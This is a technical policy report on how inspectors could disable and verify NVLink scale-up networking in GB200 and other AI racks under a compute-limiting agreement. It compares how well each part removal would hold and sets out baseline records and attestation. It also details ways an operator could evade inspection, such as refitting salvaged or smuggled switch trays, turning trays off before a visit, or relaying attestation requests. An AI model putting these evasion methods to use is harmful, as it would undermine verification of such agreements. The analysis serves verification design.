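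Switch trays from NVIDIA's next-generation rack, Vera Rubin, probably won't work in a GB200 rack. Vera Rubin sends signals in both directions at once over each pair of wires, while the GB200 uses separate pairs for sending and receiving, so the newer trays would work only if their chips also supported the older method. GB300 switch trays are more likely to work because the GB300 uses the same generation of NVLink as the GB200.

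### What NVLink Fusion opens to other companies

Since 2025, NVIDIA has licensed parts of NVLink to other chip companies through a program called NVLink Fusion. A licensee can build NVLink ports into its own processor or accelerator. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* describes two permitted uses at the launch:

- A company can add NVLink ports to its own CPU and connect it to NVIDIA's GPUs.
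- A company can add them to its own accelerator and connect it to NVIDIA's CPUs.

The license did not cover the NVSwitch, and it did not let a company combine its own CPUs and accelerators through NVIDIA's switches. Later terms are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* reports that every NVLink Fusion system must include at least one NVIDIA CPU, GPU or switch, and that NVIDIA chooses who gets a license.

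The first companies to offer design services and technology for the program, according to NVIDIA, were MediaTek, Marvell, Alchip, Astera Labs, Synopsys and Cadence. Fujitsu and Qualcomm signed up to add NVLink to their CPUs, and NVIDIA lists Amazon's planned Trainium4 accelerator as another user. The program grew further in 2026:

- **March:** NVIDIA invested $2 billion in Marvell, which will supply custom accelerators and networking.
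- **August:** NVIDIA and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek made a $3.5 billion deal to build custom AI chips, as Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA’s $3.5B MediaTek Deal Supercharges NVLink Fusion For Custom AI Chips*, reported.
- **September:** d-Matrix, a US company that makes inference chips, adopted the technology, NVIDIA announced.
- **November:** NVIDIA announced a project with the South Korean chip designer Rebellions and the telecom company SK Telecom.

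The Marvell deal comes closest to creating a second source of switches. Marvell (2026) promised "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking", which could mean a switch chip. But Liang cautions in *NVLink licensing reshapes semiconductor alliance; potential Broadcom truce* that the wording does not necessarily commit Marvell to supporting the NVSwitch. Even if Marvell produced a switch, it might be for the newer generation of NVLink and not work with GB200 GPUs.

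The program also teaches licensees how to build an NVLink port. A switch chip consists largely of many such ports and the circuits that route data between them. None of the companies named here is based in mainland China, but a government might obtain the port design by hiring a licensee's engineers or stealing its files. That would save it part of the work of copying the switch, but it would still lack the design of the routing circuits and control software.

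### The spine

The spine contains no chips, so a new supplier would not need an advanced chip factory. The US company Amphenol was NVIDIA's main supplier of the spine when the GB200 launched. Patel and colleagues counted three suppliers in all but did not name the other two in the public part of their article.

At least one Chinese company, Luxshare, has worked on these parts. TrendForce's *Luxshare Reportedly Enters NVIDIA’s Chain, Eyeing at AI Chip Business* (2024) relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report that Luxshare, a large Apple supplier, had developed connectors, power parts and cooling parts for the GB200. Luxshare settled a patent dispute with Amphenol in 2022. Wang and Xu, analysts at the broker Bernstein, thought it likely in *中国下一批赢家* ("China's next winners") that Luxshare would take some of Amphenol's share of GB300 backplane connectors. Neither source shows that Luxshare has supplied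 a complete spine, but it is probably the best-placed company in mainland China to make one.

More suppliers may follow. *FIT wins Amphenol patent license, expands AI interconnect push* (Tu, 2026) reports that Foxconn's connector company FIT licensed Amphenol's patents for high-speed backplane connectors in September 2026. Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* lists connectors from Molex, TE and Samtec that are rated for the same signal speed as Amphenol's. Their designs differ, so these connectors may not plug into a GB200 tray, but the companies have the skills to make one that would.

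Most of the cost of a cable is in its connectors and in attaching the wires to them. A connector holds many pairs of wires close together and has to keep their signals from interfering with each other. Connector Tips explains that a second supplier of connectors at this speed has to match the original's materials, dimensions and electrical behavior. Molex, one of the world's largest connector makers, licensed the specifications and test methods when it became the second supplier of a Samtec product.

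The number of joints makes quality control difficult. Each of the spine's 5,184 pairs needs attaching at both ends, which makes 10,368 attachments per rack. NVIDIA's standard software requires every link to work, so a single bad one can cause trouble. If faults are independent and each attachment fails with probability p, the chance of a perfect spine is:

(1 − p)^10,368

| Faulty attachments | Chance that a new spine has no faults |
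|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

A factory can test cartridges and repair the bad ones, so a high fault rate would slow production but not prevent it. A small-scale producer could also inspect its cartridges more than a commercial factory could afford to.

NVIDIA has shared some of the dimensions that a manufacturer would need to copy an NVLink cartridge. Its announcement, included in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #B200*, says it gave the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, the mechanical designs of the rack and trays and the dimensions of the space that the cartridges occupy. These documents would help a manufacturer make a cartridge that fits the rack, but not necessarily one that carries a clean signal. A government that kept an original cartridge could take it apart to learn the rest of the design.

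The spine would not be expensive to replace. Some investors estimated the NVLink copper at $3,000 per GPU, or $216,000 per rack. Patel and colleagues called this far too high, because the investors had apparently used the retail price of ordinary network cables. Even $216,000 would be only about 7% of the rack's $3.1 million price. A government that wanted a few hundred spines would worry more about development time than cost. An experienced connector maker with an original to copy is more likely to need months than years, although no one has published an attempt that would confirm this.

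Spines may also remain in production after NVIDIA stops selling the GB200. According to Chu and colleagues, the Vera Rubin rack has the same number of NVLink cables as the GB200 rack, and its compute boards have the same rear connectors in the same positions. A Vera Rubin spine might therefore fit a GB200 rack, but nobody seems to have published a test.

### Transceivers and network cards

Removing transceivers would be a minor inconvenience to a country with its own suppliers. The modules plug into standard sockets, and many companies sell them. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 42 million data-center modules with speeds of at least 400 Gb/s shipped in 2025. It reported in June that almost 20 million more shipped in the first quarter of 2026.

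Chinese companies make most optical modules. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that they account for nearly two thirds of modules and about 60% of revenue. Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026), which cites the research firm LightCounting, gives a similar revenue share and counts seven Chinese companies among the top ten. Cignal AI ranked China's Innolight first by 2025 revenue, with more than $5 billion, followed by China's Eoptolink and the US company Coherent. Counterpoint also ranks Innolight first, with about 27% of revenue, but places Coherent second, with about 17%.

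At the first-quarter rate, the industry makes about 220,000 modules a day. A site with 100,000 GPUs needs 100,000 modules at the rack end, which is less than half a day's production. The 113 racks that could train Llama 3.1 in 60 days need 8,136, or about an hour's production. The switches at the other end of the fibers need modules too, and only some of the industry's output would be the right type, but there would still be plenty of suitable modules.

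The modules would also be cheap. In 2024, Patel and colleagues put the price of a 1.6 Tb/s module at about $850. The GB200's standard network cards need only 400 Gb/s modules, which should cost less. Even at $850 each, 72 would cost about $61,000, or 2% of the price of the rack.

Chinese module makers depend on foreign suppliers for some components. According to Counterpoint Research, Innolight and Eoptolink buy their signal-processing chips from the US companies Broadcom and Marvell, and many of their lasers from US and Japanese companies. Large-scale production could suffer if those suppliers stopped selling to China, but a company that makes millions of modules probably has enough components in stock for a few thousand more. Some newer modules, called linear pluggable optics, don't use the signal-processing chip. I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion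 in 2026* reports that the industry is moving toward these designs to save power.

Overseas buyers account for more than 90% of Chinese companies' revenue from their fastest optical transceivers, according to Counterpoint Research, and some of the factories are in Thailand. The US Federal Communications Commission considered restricting Chinese transceivers in 2026 but left them out of its new rules, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle* (Lee, 2026). Counterpoint Research had warned that Western companies could not replace the Chinese supply within one to two years. If the collapse of an agreement stopped exports, Chinese companies would have far more transceivers than China's data centers could use.

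The ConnectX-7 network cards are harder to replace than transceivers because NVIDIA designs both the chip and the special board that carries it in the GB200. But most H100 servers use the same chip, so a government could salvage chips from older equipment and fit them to copied boards. The front-end cards are easier to replace than the ConnectX-7 cards because the trays do not depend on NVIDIA's BlueField-3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already use their own designs instead.

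### Switch trays that already exist

A government would not need a new NVSwitch chip if it could get hold of enough existing trays. The GB200 and GB300 racks have one switch tray for every eight GPUs. The available shipment figures count GPUs, not racks. IntuitionLabs gives forecasts of about 420,000 Blackwell GPUs (the generation in these racks) for the second half of 2024 and at least 1.5 million for 2025. Chu and colleagues report that most Blackwell GPUs go into racks instead of eight-GPU servers, but do not publish the exact share. Using the combined forecast of 1.92 million GPUs:

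switch trays = 1.92 million × share in NVL72 racks ÷ 8

| Share of GPUs in NVL72 racks | Racks | Switch trays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13,000 | 120,000 |
| 80% | 21,000 | 192,000 |

These figures are rough because they rely on forecasts and an assumed share. They also exclude 2026 shipments, so the true number is probably much higher. Some early buyers chose the two-rack version, which has 18 switch trays. Half of each chip's connections in those trays lead to the front, so the trays would not work in an ordinary NVL72 without changes.

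Refitting 113 racks would take 1,017 switch trays, or less than 1% of even the lower estimate. A government could collect them from several sources:

- **Spares.** Data centers keep replacement trays because switches fail. If operators hold one spare for every 50 trays in use, an assumed rate, there are 2,400 to 3,800 spares worldwide. That is enough for 270 to 430 racks, though no single country would have them all.
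- **Other racks.** An operator could take switch trays from racks outside the agreement or from racks with failed GPUs.
- **Scrapped racks.** Few GB200 racks are old enough to scrap. Chu and colleagues report that most operators spread the cost of such equipment over five or six years, so racks from late 2024 may start leaving service around 2030. Cheap second-hand trays would then become more common.
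- **Eight-GPU servers.** Servers with B200 GPUs contain NVSwitch chips of the same generation, but soldered to a circuit board. A workshop would have to remove the chips undamaged and build new trays around them.
- **The removed parts.** Stripping a site of 100,000 GPUs would yield 12,500 working switch trays, enough for a dozen groups of 113 racks.

Inspectors would therefore have to guard or destroy the trays they remove. Otherwise, the agreement itself would create the largest stock of spares.

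Resale and smuggling are harder to measure. US prosecutors have brought several cases over NVIDIA GPUs smuggled to China, but there seem to be no public figures for switch trays. A smuggler could ship a switch tray separately from the rack, and an agreement that registers hardware by computing power and memory, as MIRI's draft does, would not cover it. An agreement to remove switch trays would need a separate register of installed trays, spares and new production.

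The trays would be easiest to register at the factory. If Foxconn still builds all of them, its production records would give inspectors a nearly complete list of serial numbers, and inspectors could then ask owners to account for each one. Records of past sales would be less reliable, because trays may have changed hands or been sent for repair.

### Substitutes that bypass NVLink

An operator could connect the GPUs without NVLink. The simplest way is to use the ConnectX-7 cards already in each tray with ordinary Ethernet or InfiniBand switches. The tray needs no new parts, but each GPU gets only an eighteenth of NVLink's speed.

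A single Tomahawk 5 switch could connect all the GPUs in a rack. Its 51.2 Tb/s is enough for 128 ports at 400 Gb/s, and the rack has 72 GPUs. For larger clusters, Chu and colleagues give a formula for how many GPUs a network can connect, where k is the number of ports on each switch and L is the number of layers of switches:

GPUs = 2 × (k / 2)^L

A two-layer network of 128-port switches can connect 8,192 GPUs. That is slightly more than the 8,125 that could train Llama 3.1 in 60 days with NVLink, although training would take longer without it. The network would need 192 switches, with 128 connected to the GPUs and 64 linking those 128 together. Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA all sell suitable switch hardware, and a country without access to their products could use a larger number of slower switches.

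An operator whose ConnectX-7 cards were gone could fit another maker's. Patel and colleagues describe what Amazon would need to do this in a GB200:

1. An adapter board that plugs into the network-card connectors on the main board and leads the signals to the front of the tray.
2. A separate PCIe switch chip, because NVIDIA's network cards have one built in and most others do not.
3. New cooling, because the standard cooling plate fits only NVIDIA's cards.
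4. A tray twice as tall, to allow enough air to reach the new cards.

These changes take engineering work but no secret technology. The GPUs and their main boards can stay as they are. The taller trays would not all fit in one rack, so the operator would need more racks or a separate box for the cards.

PCIe could also connect trays without network cards. In Norton's wiring diagram, each Grace CPU has three wide PCIe connections, two for the ConnectX-7 cards and one for the front-end card. At PCIe 5 speeds, each carries about 64 GB/s one way. Using all three would give each of the board's two GPUs about 96 GB/s, nearly twice the speed of the standard network cards but only about a ninth of NVLink's. The operator would need adapter boards, external PCIe switches and special software, since PCIe normally connects one computer to its own devices. For most operators, the gain over Ethernet would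 not justify the work.

UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, would not help an installed GB200. *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion to allow custom CPUs and AI Accelerators* lists AMD, Broadcom and Intel among UALink's backers. By The Next Platform's figures, one UALink connection carries 100 GB/s each way, so nine would match a GB200 GPU's NVLink. But the GB200's GPUs have no UALink ports, and a new board could not add them because the ports are part of the GPU chip. An operator would need either different accelerators or a chip that translated between NVLink and UALink. Designers of that chip, like anyone copying an NVSwitch, would first have to master NVLink.

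Some companies are also developing Ethernet switches for scale-up networks, with shorter delays than ordinary Ethernet. A GB200 tray could connect to such a switch only through its network cards. The shorter delays might help a little, but the cards would still limit each GPU to 50 GB/s.

| Substitute | Can it connect an installed GB200 tray? | Highest speed per GPU, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet or InfiniBand with the existing ConnectX-7 cards | Yes, with cables, transceivers and switches | 50 GB/s |
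| Ethernet or InfiniBand with another maker's cards | Yes, with an adapter board, a PCIe switch and new cooling | Up to about 64 GB/s, depending on the card |
| PCIe between trays | Yes, with adapter boards, external switches and special software | About 96 GB/s |
| Ethernet scale-up switch | Only through the network cards | 50 GB/s |
| UALink | No, it needs different accelerators or a translator chip | Not applicable |

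Preventing substitution therefore depends on blocking the network ports. Through open ports, an operator could replace part of NVLink's function with equipment from many suppliers. If inspectors had blocked the ports and removed the ConnectX-7 cards, the operator would have to open and modify every tray, which would be easier to notice than a new cable.

### How well each removal would hold

This ranking lists the parts from hardest to easiest to replace. It is a judgment based on the supply of each part, and it assumes that the country has its own electronics industry but no help from NVIDIA, and that inspectors have taken away the original parts.

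| Part removed | Main suppliers | Easiest way to replace it | How well the removal would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine switch trays | NVIDIA, with TSMC and Foxconn | Find hidden, second-hand or smuggled trays | Probably for years if inspectors account for existing trays, but poorly if they don't |
| The whole spine | Amphenol and at least two others | Copy an original cartridge | Probably for months |
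| ConnectX-7 cards | NVIDIA | Salvage chips from H100 servers, or fit other cards with an adapter board | Probably for months, because every tray needs work |
| Front-end network cards | NVIDIA and large cloud companies | Fit another maker's card | Weeks at most |
| Scale-out transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent and many others | Buy new ones | Hours or days |

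## How does the answer change for other rack designs?

A rule that required removing switch trays would work on NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks but miss much of the other hardware in use. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, the switch chips share a circuit board with the GPUs. Google's TPUs link directly to one another, and Huawei joins its servers with thousands of optical transceivers.

### NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers

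HGX is NVIDIA's name for an eight-GPU board that other companies build into servers. It was the standard design before the GB200 and is still sold. NVIDIA's table of NVLink generations lists only groups of eight GPUs for the H100 generation, and groups of eight or 72 for Blackwell and Rubin.

The NVLink connections on an HGX board are copper traces inside the board. Patel and colleagues describe four switch chips beside the eight GPUs on the H100 version. Kennedy (2025) notes that NVIDIA moved the switch chips to the center of the board for the B200, which shortens the traces.

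Ordinary service work does not separate the switches from the GPUs. Dell tells technicians servicing an older A100 server to replace the whole board and not to remove any GPUs from it. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* requires the server to be taken out of its rack first, and calls for a trained technician, two people and a lift that can carry 181 kilograms. The contents list of NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* includes no procedure for the GPU board.

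An agreement could require workers to destroy the switch chips in place, but this might damage the GPUs, and the owner could restore NVLink only with a new board. Removing the switch chips' cooling would be less destructive, but Lenovo uses one cold plate for both the switches and the retimers, chips that refresh fast signals. Without the plate, the GPUs could lose their connection to the rest of the server.

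The practical option is to unplug the server's network cables and leave NVLink alone, so the eight GPUs stay connected at full NVLink speed. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB of memory and about as much computing power as 18 H100s. A single server therefore exceeds both limits in MIRI's draft agreement (1,280 GB and 16 H100s), unlike a GB200 compute tray.

### Paired racks and four-GPU servers

The two-rack version of the GB200, called NVL36x2, has 36 GPUs and nine switch trays in each rack. Each switch tray has 18 sockets at the front, and 162 copper cables join the two racks. The cables can carry everything that one rack's GPUs can send:

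- 36 GPUs × 7.2 Tb/s = 259 Tb/s
- 162 cables × 1.6 Tb/s = 259 Tb/s

Unplugging these cables is the easiest way to shrink an NVLink group in any of NVIDIA's designs. At one minute per plug, a technician could disconnect one end of all 162 cables in under three hours, without a lift or any contact with the coolant. But full-speed NVLink would still connect the 36 GPUs in each rack, which are equivalent to about 91 H100s. Disabling NVLink completely would mean removing 18 switch trays instead of nine.

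In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected most GB200 buyers to choose the paired version because few data centers could supply 120 kilowatts to one rack, but there seems to be no public count of how many of each version operators installed. NVIDIA does not offer a paired version of its next rack, according to Chu and colleagues.

The GB200 NVL4 is a smaller design with four GPUs and no switch chips. In Lenovo's version, a tray holds two boards, and an "interposer" board carries NVLink between them. Lenovo's *SC777 V4 parts list* lists the interposer as a separate part, so technicians can remove it without replacing the GPUs. They first have to take out the tray and remove its cover, a cross bar and the rear wall, according to Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board*. They also need a special fixture, according to Lenovo's *Remove the NVLink interposer board*. Without the interposer, NVLink would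 connect at most the two GPUs on each board.

### Vera Rubin NVL72

Vera Rubin NVL72 succeeds the GB200 and GB300 racks. Tom's Hardware saw Vera Rubin racks running real workloads at NVIDIA's engineering lab in July 2026, and NVIDIA has since said the product is ramping into full production. Most installed NVIDIA hardware is therefore still older.

The rack still has 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and a copper spine. Each switch tray now has four switch chips instead of two, and NVLink is twice as fast, at 1,800 GB/s per GPU in one direction.

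Operators can swap the switch trays while the rack runs. NVIDIA says the rack can work partly filled, and that traffic reroutes around an offline switch without interrupting active jobs. Inspectors could therefore remove switch trays with less disruption than on a GB200, but the operator could also put them back without a shutdown.

Removing only some of the trays would achieve much less than on the GB200, where NVIDIA's software disables NVLink if one is missing. Each Vera Rubin switch tray carries a ninth of every GPU's NVLink traffic, so:

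speed per GPU = remaining switch trays × 200 GB/s

With eight of the nine trays in place, 1,600 GB/s would remain. NVIDIA does not say how many trays can be missing before NVLink stops, so an agreement would have to require removing all nine.

Even then, each GPU would have 200 GB/s of scale-out networking, four times as much as in a standard GB200 rack. These network cards are also easier to remove than the GB200's. Chu and colleagues describe four modules at the front of each compute tray, each with two network cards, two transceiver sockets and a slot for a solid-state drive. The modules plug into a circuit board in the middle of the tray. Inspectors could pull out all four modules without touching the GPUs, but the tray would have to be offline and would lose the drives in those modules.

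Removing NVLink also leaves a more powerful tray. Chu and colleagues put the new GPU at about 1.6 times the GB200's speed on 16-bit numbers, so the tray's four GPUs are equivalent to about 16 H100s, which is the draft agreement's limit. They have 1,152 GB of memory, enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter, while a GB200 tray does not have enough. Removing NVLink would therefore interfere less with permitted services but also do less to limit training on a single tray.

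### Kyber and optical NVLink

Kyber is NVIDIA's planned rack for 144 GPUs. It replaces the spine with a midplane, a rigid circuit board that compute trays plug into from the front and switch trays from the back. ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* shows an early version with 72 connectors on one side.

NVIDIA displayed a revised design in March 2026. Lockwood, who examined it, counted 36 compute trays and guessed that six switch trays would serve them. SemiAnalysis gives 12 switch trays with six chips each, which fits the published speeds better:

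- 144 GPUs × 14.4 Tb/s = 2,074 Tb/s
- 72 switch chips × 28.8 Tb/s = 2,074 Tb/s

The switch trays should slide out of the back, so removing them would probably be ordinary service work. Removing the two midplanes would be harder because trays plug into both sides. Lockwood also worried about bent pins and estimated that the rack's 2025 prototype had more than 87,000 NVLink pins.

A missing midplane would be much harder to replace than a missing spine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes the midplane as a 78-layer board of nearly one square meter. SemiAnalysis attributes the delay to problems manufacturing the board. NVIDIA replied only, "Our roadmap is intact." If NVIDIA and its suppliers are struggling to make the board, a government working without them would probably need years.

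Because of the delay, SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to sell many more of its current type of rack, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. NVIDIA also dropped a plan to join two of those racks back to back after cloud companies objected to the unusual design and the maintenance it would need.

Another design, NVL576, would connect eight racks with optical NVLink and keep copper inside each rack. Unplugging the fibers would leave eight separate groups of 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis expects small volumes at first, probably using co-packaged optics, which build the optical parts into the switch chip's package. With co-packaged optics, inspectors could still unplug the fibers but would have no separate transceivers to remove.

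### Huawei, Google, Amazon and AMD

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads one scale-up network over 16 racks. Twelve hold 384 Ascend 910C chips in servers of eight, and four hold switches. Each server also has switch chips on its own board. Traffic between servers travels over fiber, at seven 400 Gb/s transceivers per chip with a matching set at the switches:

384 × 7 × 2 = 5,376 transceivers

Technicians can unplug these by hand, which leaves groups of eight chips connected through their own boards. Huawei scheduled a much larger successor, the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips, for late 2026, and the Atlas 960 with 15,488 for late 2027. The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in each compute cabinet and links the cabinets optically, so unplugging the optics could leave connected groups of up to 64 chips.

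Google's TPUs have no equivalent of an NVSwitch. In its Ironwood generation, which scales to 9,216 chips, each rack holds 64 TPUs arranged logically as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Every TPU links to six neighbors, and the links take three forms:

- **Within a tray of four TPUs:** traces on the circuit board, 64 links per rack
- **Between trays:** 80 copper cables per rack
- **Between racks:** 96 optical links per rack, which pass through switches that steer light with mirrors

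Unplugging the optical links would split a pod of thousands of chips into groups of 64. Unplugging the copper cables as well would leave groups of four, which nobody could split further without damaging the boards.

Amazon's Trainium2 UltraServer also uses direct links, with cables joining four servers of 16 chips each. Unplugging those cables would leave separate groups of 16 chips. Amazon said in late 2025 that one of its clusters had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, so an agreement could not treat this design as minor. The newer Trainium3 UltraServer joins up to 144 chips through switches, which are probably on removable trays.

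AMD's Helios is the closest to the GB200, with 72 GPUs, separate switch trays and copper cabling in a wider rack. AMD planned to deliver the first racks in the second half of 2026. AMD's older eight-GPU servers link the GPUs directly, according to Patel and colleagues, so they have no switches to remove.

| Design | Where the scale-up links are | Can ordinary service work remove them? | Largest group left on scale-up links |
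|---|---|---|---|
| HGX servers | Traces and switch chips on the GPU board | No | 8 |
| Paired NVL36 racks | Spine and switch trays in each rack, 162 cables between racks | Yes | 36 without the cables, none without the switch trays |
| GB200 NVL4 | Interposer between two GPU boards | Yes, with special tools | At most 2 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Spine and switch trays | Yes, even while the rack runs | None |
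| Kyber (not yet shipping) | Midplanes and rear switch trays | Probably for the switch trays | None |
| CloudMatrix 384 | Switch chips on each server's board, optics between servers | Only the optics | 8 |
| Google Ironwood | Board traces, copper cables and optics | Only the cables and optics | 64 without the optics, 4 without the cables too |
| Trainium2 UltraServer | Direct links, with cables between servers | Yes, between servers | 16 |
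| Trainium3 UltraServer | Switches | Probably | Depends on the links inside each tray |
| AMD Helios | Copper cabling and switch trays | Probably | Depends on the links inside each tray |

The last column covers only scale-up links. In every design, the chips could still exchange data over their ordinary network until inspectors disconnected that too.

### Are newer designs easier to strip?

Vera Rubin racks are easier to strip than GB200 racks, but also easier to restore. NVIDIA says a compute tray takes about five minutes to assemble, down from more than an hour and a half. Ruining the NVLink connectors on the compute trays would therefore delay a refit less than it would on the GB200. Rebuilding the trays at a site with 100,000 GPUs would take about 260 technician-days instead of 6,300, although the operator would still have to buy new boards with GPUs.

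Suppliers may also become easier to find. In October 2026, NVIDIA gave the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to the Open Compute Project (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). The contribution also includes components for connections within the rack, but it does not appear to include the switch chip, which would remain the hardest part to replace.

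Kyber and co-packaged optics move in the opposite direction, toward fewer separate parts and more that only a specialized factory can make. This would make a removal last longer on Kyber, but co-packaged optics would make it weaker, because an operator could restore the links by plugging the fibers back in unless inspectors also took the switches. NVIDIA still offers eight-GPU servers in the Rubin generation, so switch chips on the GPU board are unlikely to disappear soon.

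### Could one rule treat the parties evenly?

A rule that names parts would affect countries very differently. This table shows the largest group of chips that would still share scale-up links under two simple rules, with its computing power in H100-equivalents:

| System | Remove all optical links | Remove all separate switches |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 chips (182) | 1 chip (2.5) |
| Eight-GPU B200 server | 8 chips (18) | 8 chips (18) |
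| CloudMatrix 384 | 8 chips (6) | 8 chips (6) |
| Google Ironwood | 64 chips (149) | 64 chips (149) |

Under the optical rule, an American operator could keep a GB200 rack's NVLink intact, while a Chinese operator's CloudMatrix would be split from a system equivalent to about 300 H100s into groups equivalent to six each. China would have good reason to reject the optical rule. The switch rule reverses part of this advantage, because the GB200 loses NVLink entirely while Huawei's servers keep the links on their boards. It would barely affect the NVIDIA GPUs already in China, most of which are probably in eight-GPU servers.

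Huawei's CloudMatrix would take more work to restore than NVIDIA's GB200. At two minutes per transceiver, refitting a CloudMatrix would take about 179 technician-hours, or 36 minutes per H100-equivalent. Refitting the switch trays in a GB200 takes about 13 technician-hours, or four minutes per H100-equivalent. But China makes most of the world's transceivers, while a GB200 owner without NVIDIA's help would have to find existing switch trays. Restoring a GB200 would therefore depend more on what inspectors did with the removed parts.

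A fairer rule would limit how much computing power can share fast links and let each owner choose how to comply. For example, it could allow no more than 20 H100-equivalents to share links faster than 50 GB/s per chip. Eight-GPU B200 servers would already comply if their network cards were no faster than that. Operators of Huawei racks would have to unplug the optics, and operators of Google racks would have to unplug both the optics and the copper cables.

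GB200 owners would still be worse off, because the standard rack has no setting fixed in hardware between linking all 72 GPUs and linking none. In principle, a spine with only 576 of the usual 5,184 wire pairs could connect each group of eight GPUs to its own switch tray, at 100 GB/s per GPU. Someone would have to manufacture this spine, and NVIDIA would have to change its software to accept the missing links. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody swapped the original spine back in.

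A higher limit would avoid most of these problems. Under a limit of 200 H100-equivalents, a GB200 rack and a rack of Ironwood TPUs could both stay intact if operators disconnected them from other racks, but operators would have to split a CloudMatrix in two. A Vera Rubin rack, at about 290, would exceed the limit. Its owners would face the same all-or-nothing choice over NVLink, so even this rule would become uneven as operators replaced their racks.

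## How could inspectors record a rack's configuration?

Inspectors could check the main facts about a stripped GB200 rack by looking at it. Nine empty slots show that the switch trays are gone, and bare space behind the remaining trays shows that the spine is gone. Confirming months later that nothing has changed is harder, especially at a site with more than a thousand racks. For that, inspectors need a baseline record, an agreed description of each rack that they can compare with what they find on later visits.

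### What the record would contain

Inspectors would do best to record the configuration in two stages. NVLink still works before the removal, so they can use electronic readings to identify the parts and how they are connected. After the removal, they would record what remains and where the removed parts went.

NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* gives a standard layout that inspectors could start from. It numbers the rack's 48 positions from the bottom, with compute trays at 11 to 18 and 28 to 37 and switch trays at 19 to 27. If the switch trays have been removed, positions 19 to 27 should be empty.

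| Item | What inspectors would record | What a later change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | The contents of all 48 positions, including the empty ones | Someone put a switch tray back |
| Serial numbers | The trays, GPUs and network cards, and every removed part | Someone swapped or moved equipment |
| Photographs | The front and rear of the rack, and the inside of any altered tray | Someone added or changed a part |
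| Cable routes | Both ends of every cable | The rack has a new link to another rack or a hidden switch |
| Capped connectors | Every unused socket and its cap | Someone used a socket that should be empty |
| Firmware versions | The software built into each tray's controllers, processors and network cards | The operator updated or modified the software |
| NVLink reports | The state of each GPU's 18 links, before and after the removal | NVLink is working again |

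Recording the network sockets alone would be a large job. According to the port list in NVIDIA's user guide, each compute tray has 12: four on the ConnectX-7 cards, four on the BlueField-3 cards and four for 1 Gb/s Ethernet. That makes 216 per rack, or about 300,000 at a site with 100,000 GPUs. Inspectors would probably have to photograph the sockets and use software to compare the photographs with later ones.

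Each rack also needs a new identity label, because removing the spine removes the rack's electronic serial number. GPUs are easier to track. According to NVIDIA's partition guide, each one has a factory-set 64-bit identifier that stays the same when its tray moves to another slot. Inspectors who had recorded these identifiers could tell if an operator had replaced the compute trays and moved the originals to an undeclared rack with a working spine.

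### Inventories and link reports

The management controller in each tray can list the tray's hardware and firmware. Inspectors could collect these lists from a whole site over the management network without opening a rack. But the operator has administrator access to the controller, and can use it to replace firmware, clear the event logs and erase the controller's storage. The lists are therefore little more reliable than the operator's own declaration.

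The rack map in NVIDIA's management software is even weaker evidence. In the manual procedure, the operator enters the rack number and a script assigns each tray its standard position. The map then displays that position whether or not the tray is in it.

Link reports are more direct evidence of whether a rack's NVLink has been disabled. NVIDIA's *Verifying*, a page of health checks, gives a command that lists all 18 NVLink connections for each GPU. A working link reads 50 GB/s, and a link that is down reads "inactive". A stripped rack should therefore show 1,296 inactive links. But a link can also be inactive because a switch tray is offline, the connection is faulty, the signal has too many errors or the GPU's driver isn't running. Lenovo warns that an "Unknown" status can point to the GPU, the switch tray or the cable cartridge. An operator could refit a stripped rack and still produce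 the same readings by turning off its switch trays before an inspection.

Some readings can also be out of date. After a switch tray restarts and some links go down, a GPU's connection status can still read "Success" until someone resets the GPU. Inspectors would have to reset the GPUs before relying on that status.

Removing the switch trays also removes an independent check, because the administrator's view of NVLink comes from software on those trays. Inspectors are then left with only the compute trays' reports. Even the switch software's report on a missing switch would have been inconclusive, because it lists any switch it cannot find with an identifier of zero and a health status of "unknown".

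### What a signature proves

Attestation is stronger evidence. It is a statement about a device's identity and software, signed with a private key that only the device can use. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the process for a GB200 switch tray, which an inspector could use as follows:

1. The inspector sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
2. Security chips in the tray calculate a hash of each piece of firmware, a short code that changes if the firmware changes.
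3. The security chips sign the hashes together with the random number.
4. The tray's management controller passes the signed answers to the inspector.
5. The inspector checks that the keys have valid NVIDIA certificates and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values.

The signed answers cover the firmware of both NVSwitch chips, the management controller, the tray's main processor and a supporting chip. Another security chip signs measurements of the startup software. NVIDIA's list does not include cables, slots or active links.

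Some components in a compute tray can also sign attestation reports. NVIDIA supports attestation on its ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 network cards, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists checks on a GPU's certificates, driver and firmware.

The operator controls the route the answer takes. It cannot alter the answer without invalidating the signature, but it could block the request or forward it to a device in another building. Attestation therefore proves that a genuine device answered, but not which slot that device is in. To match a key to a particular tray, inspectors would have to connect their own computer directly to that tray.

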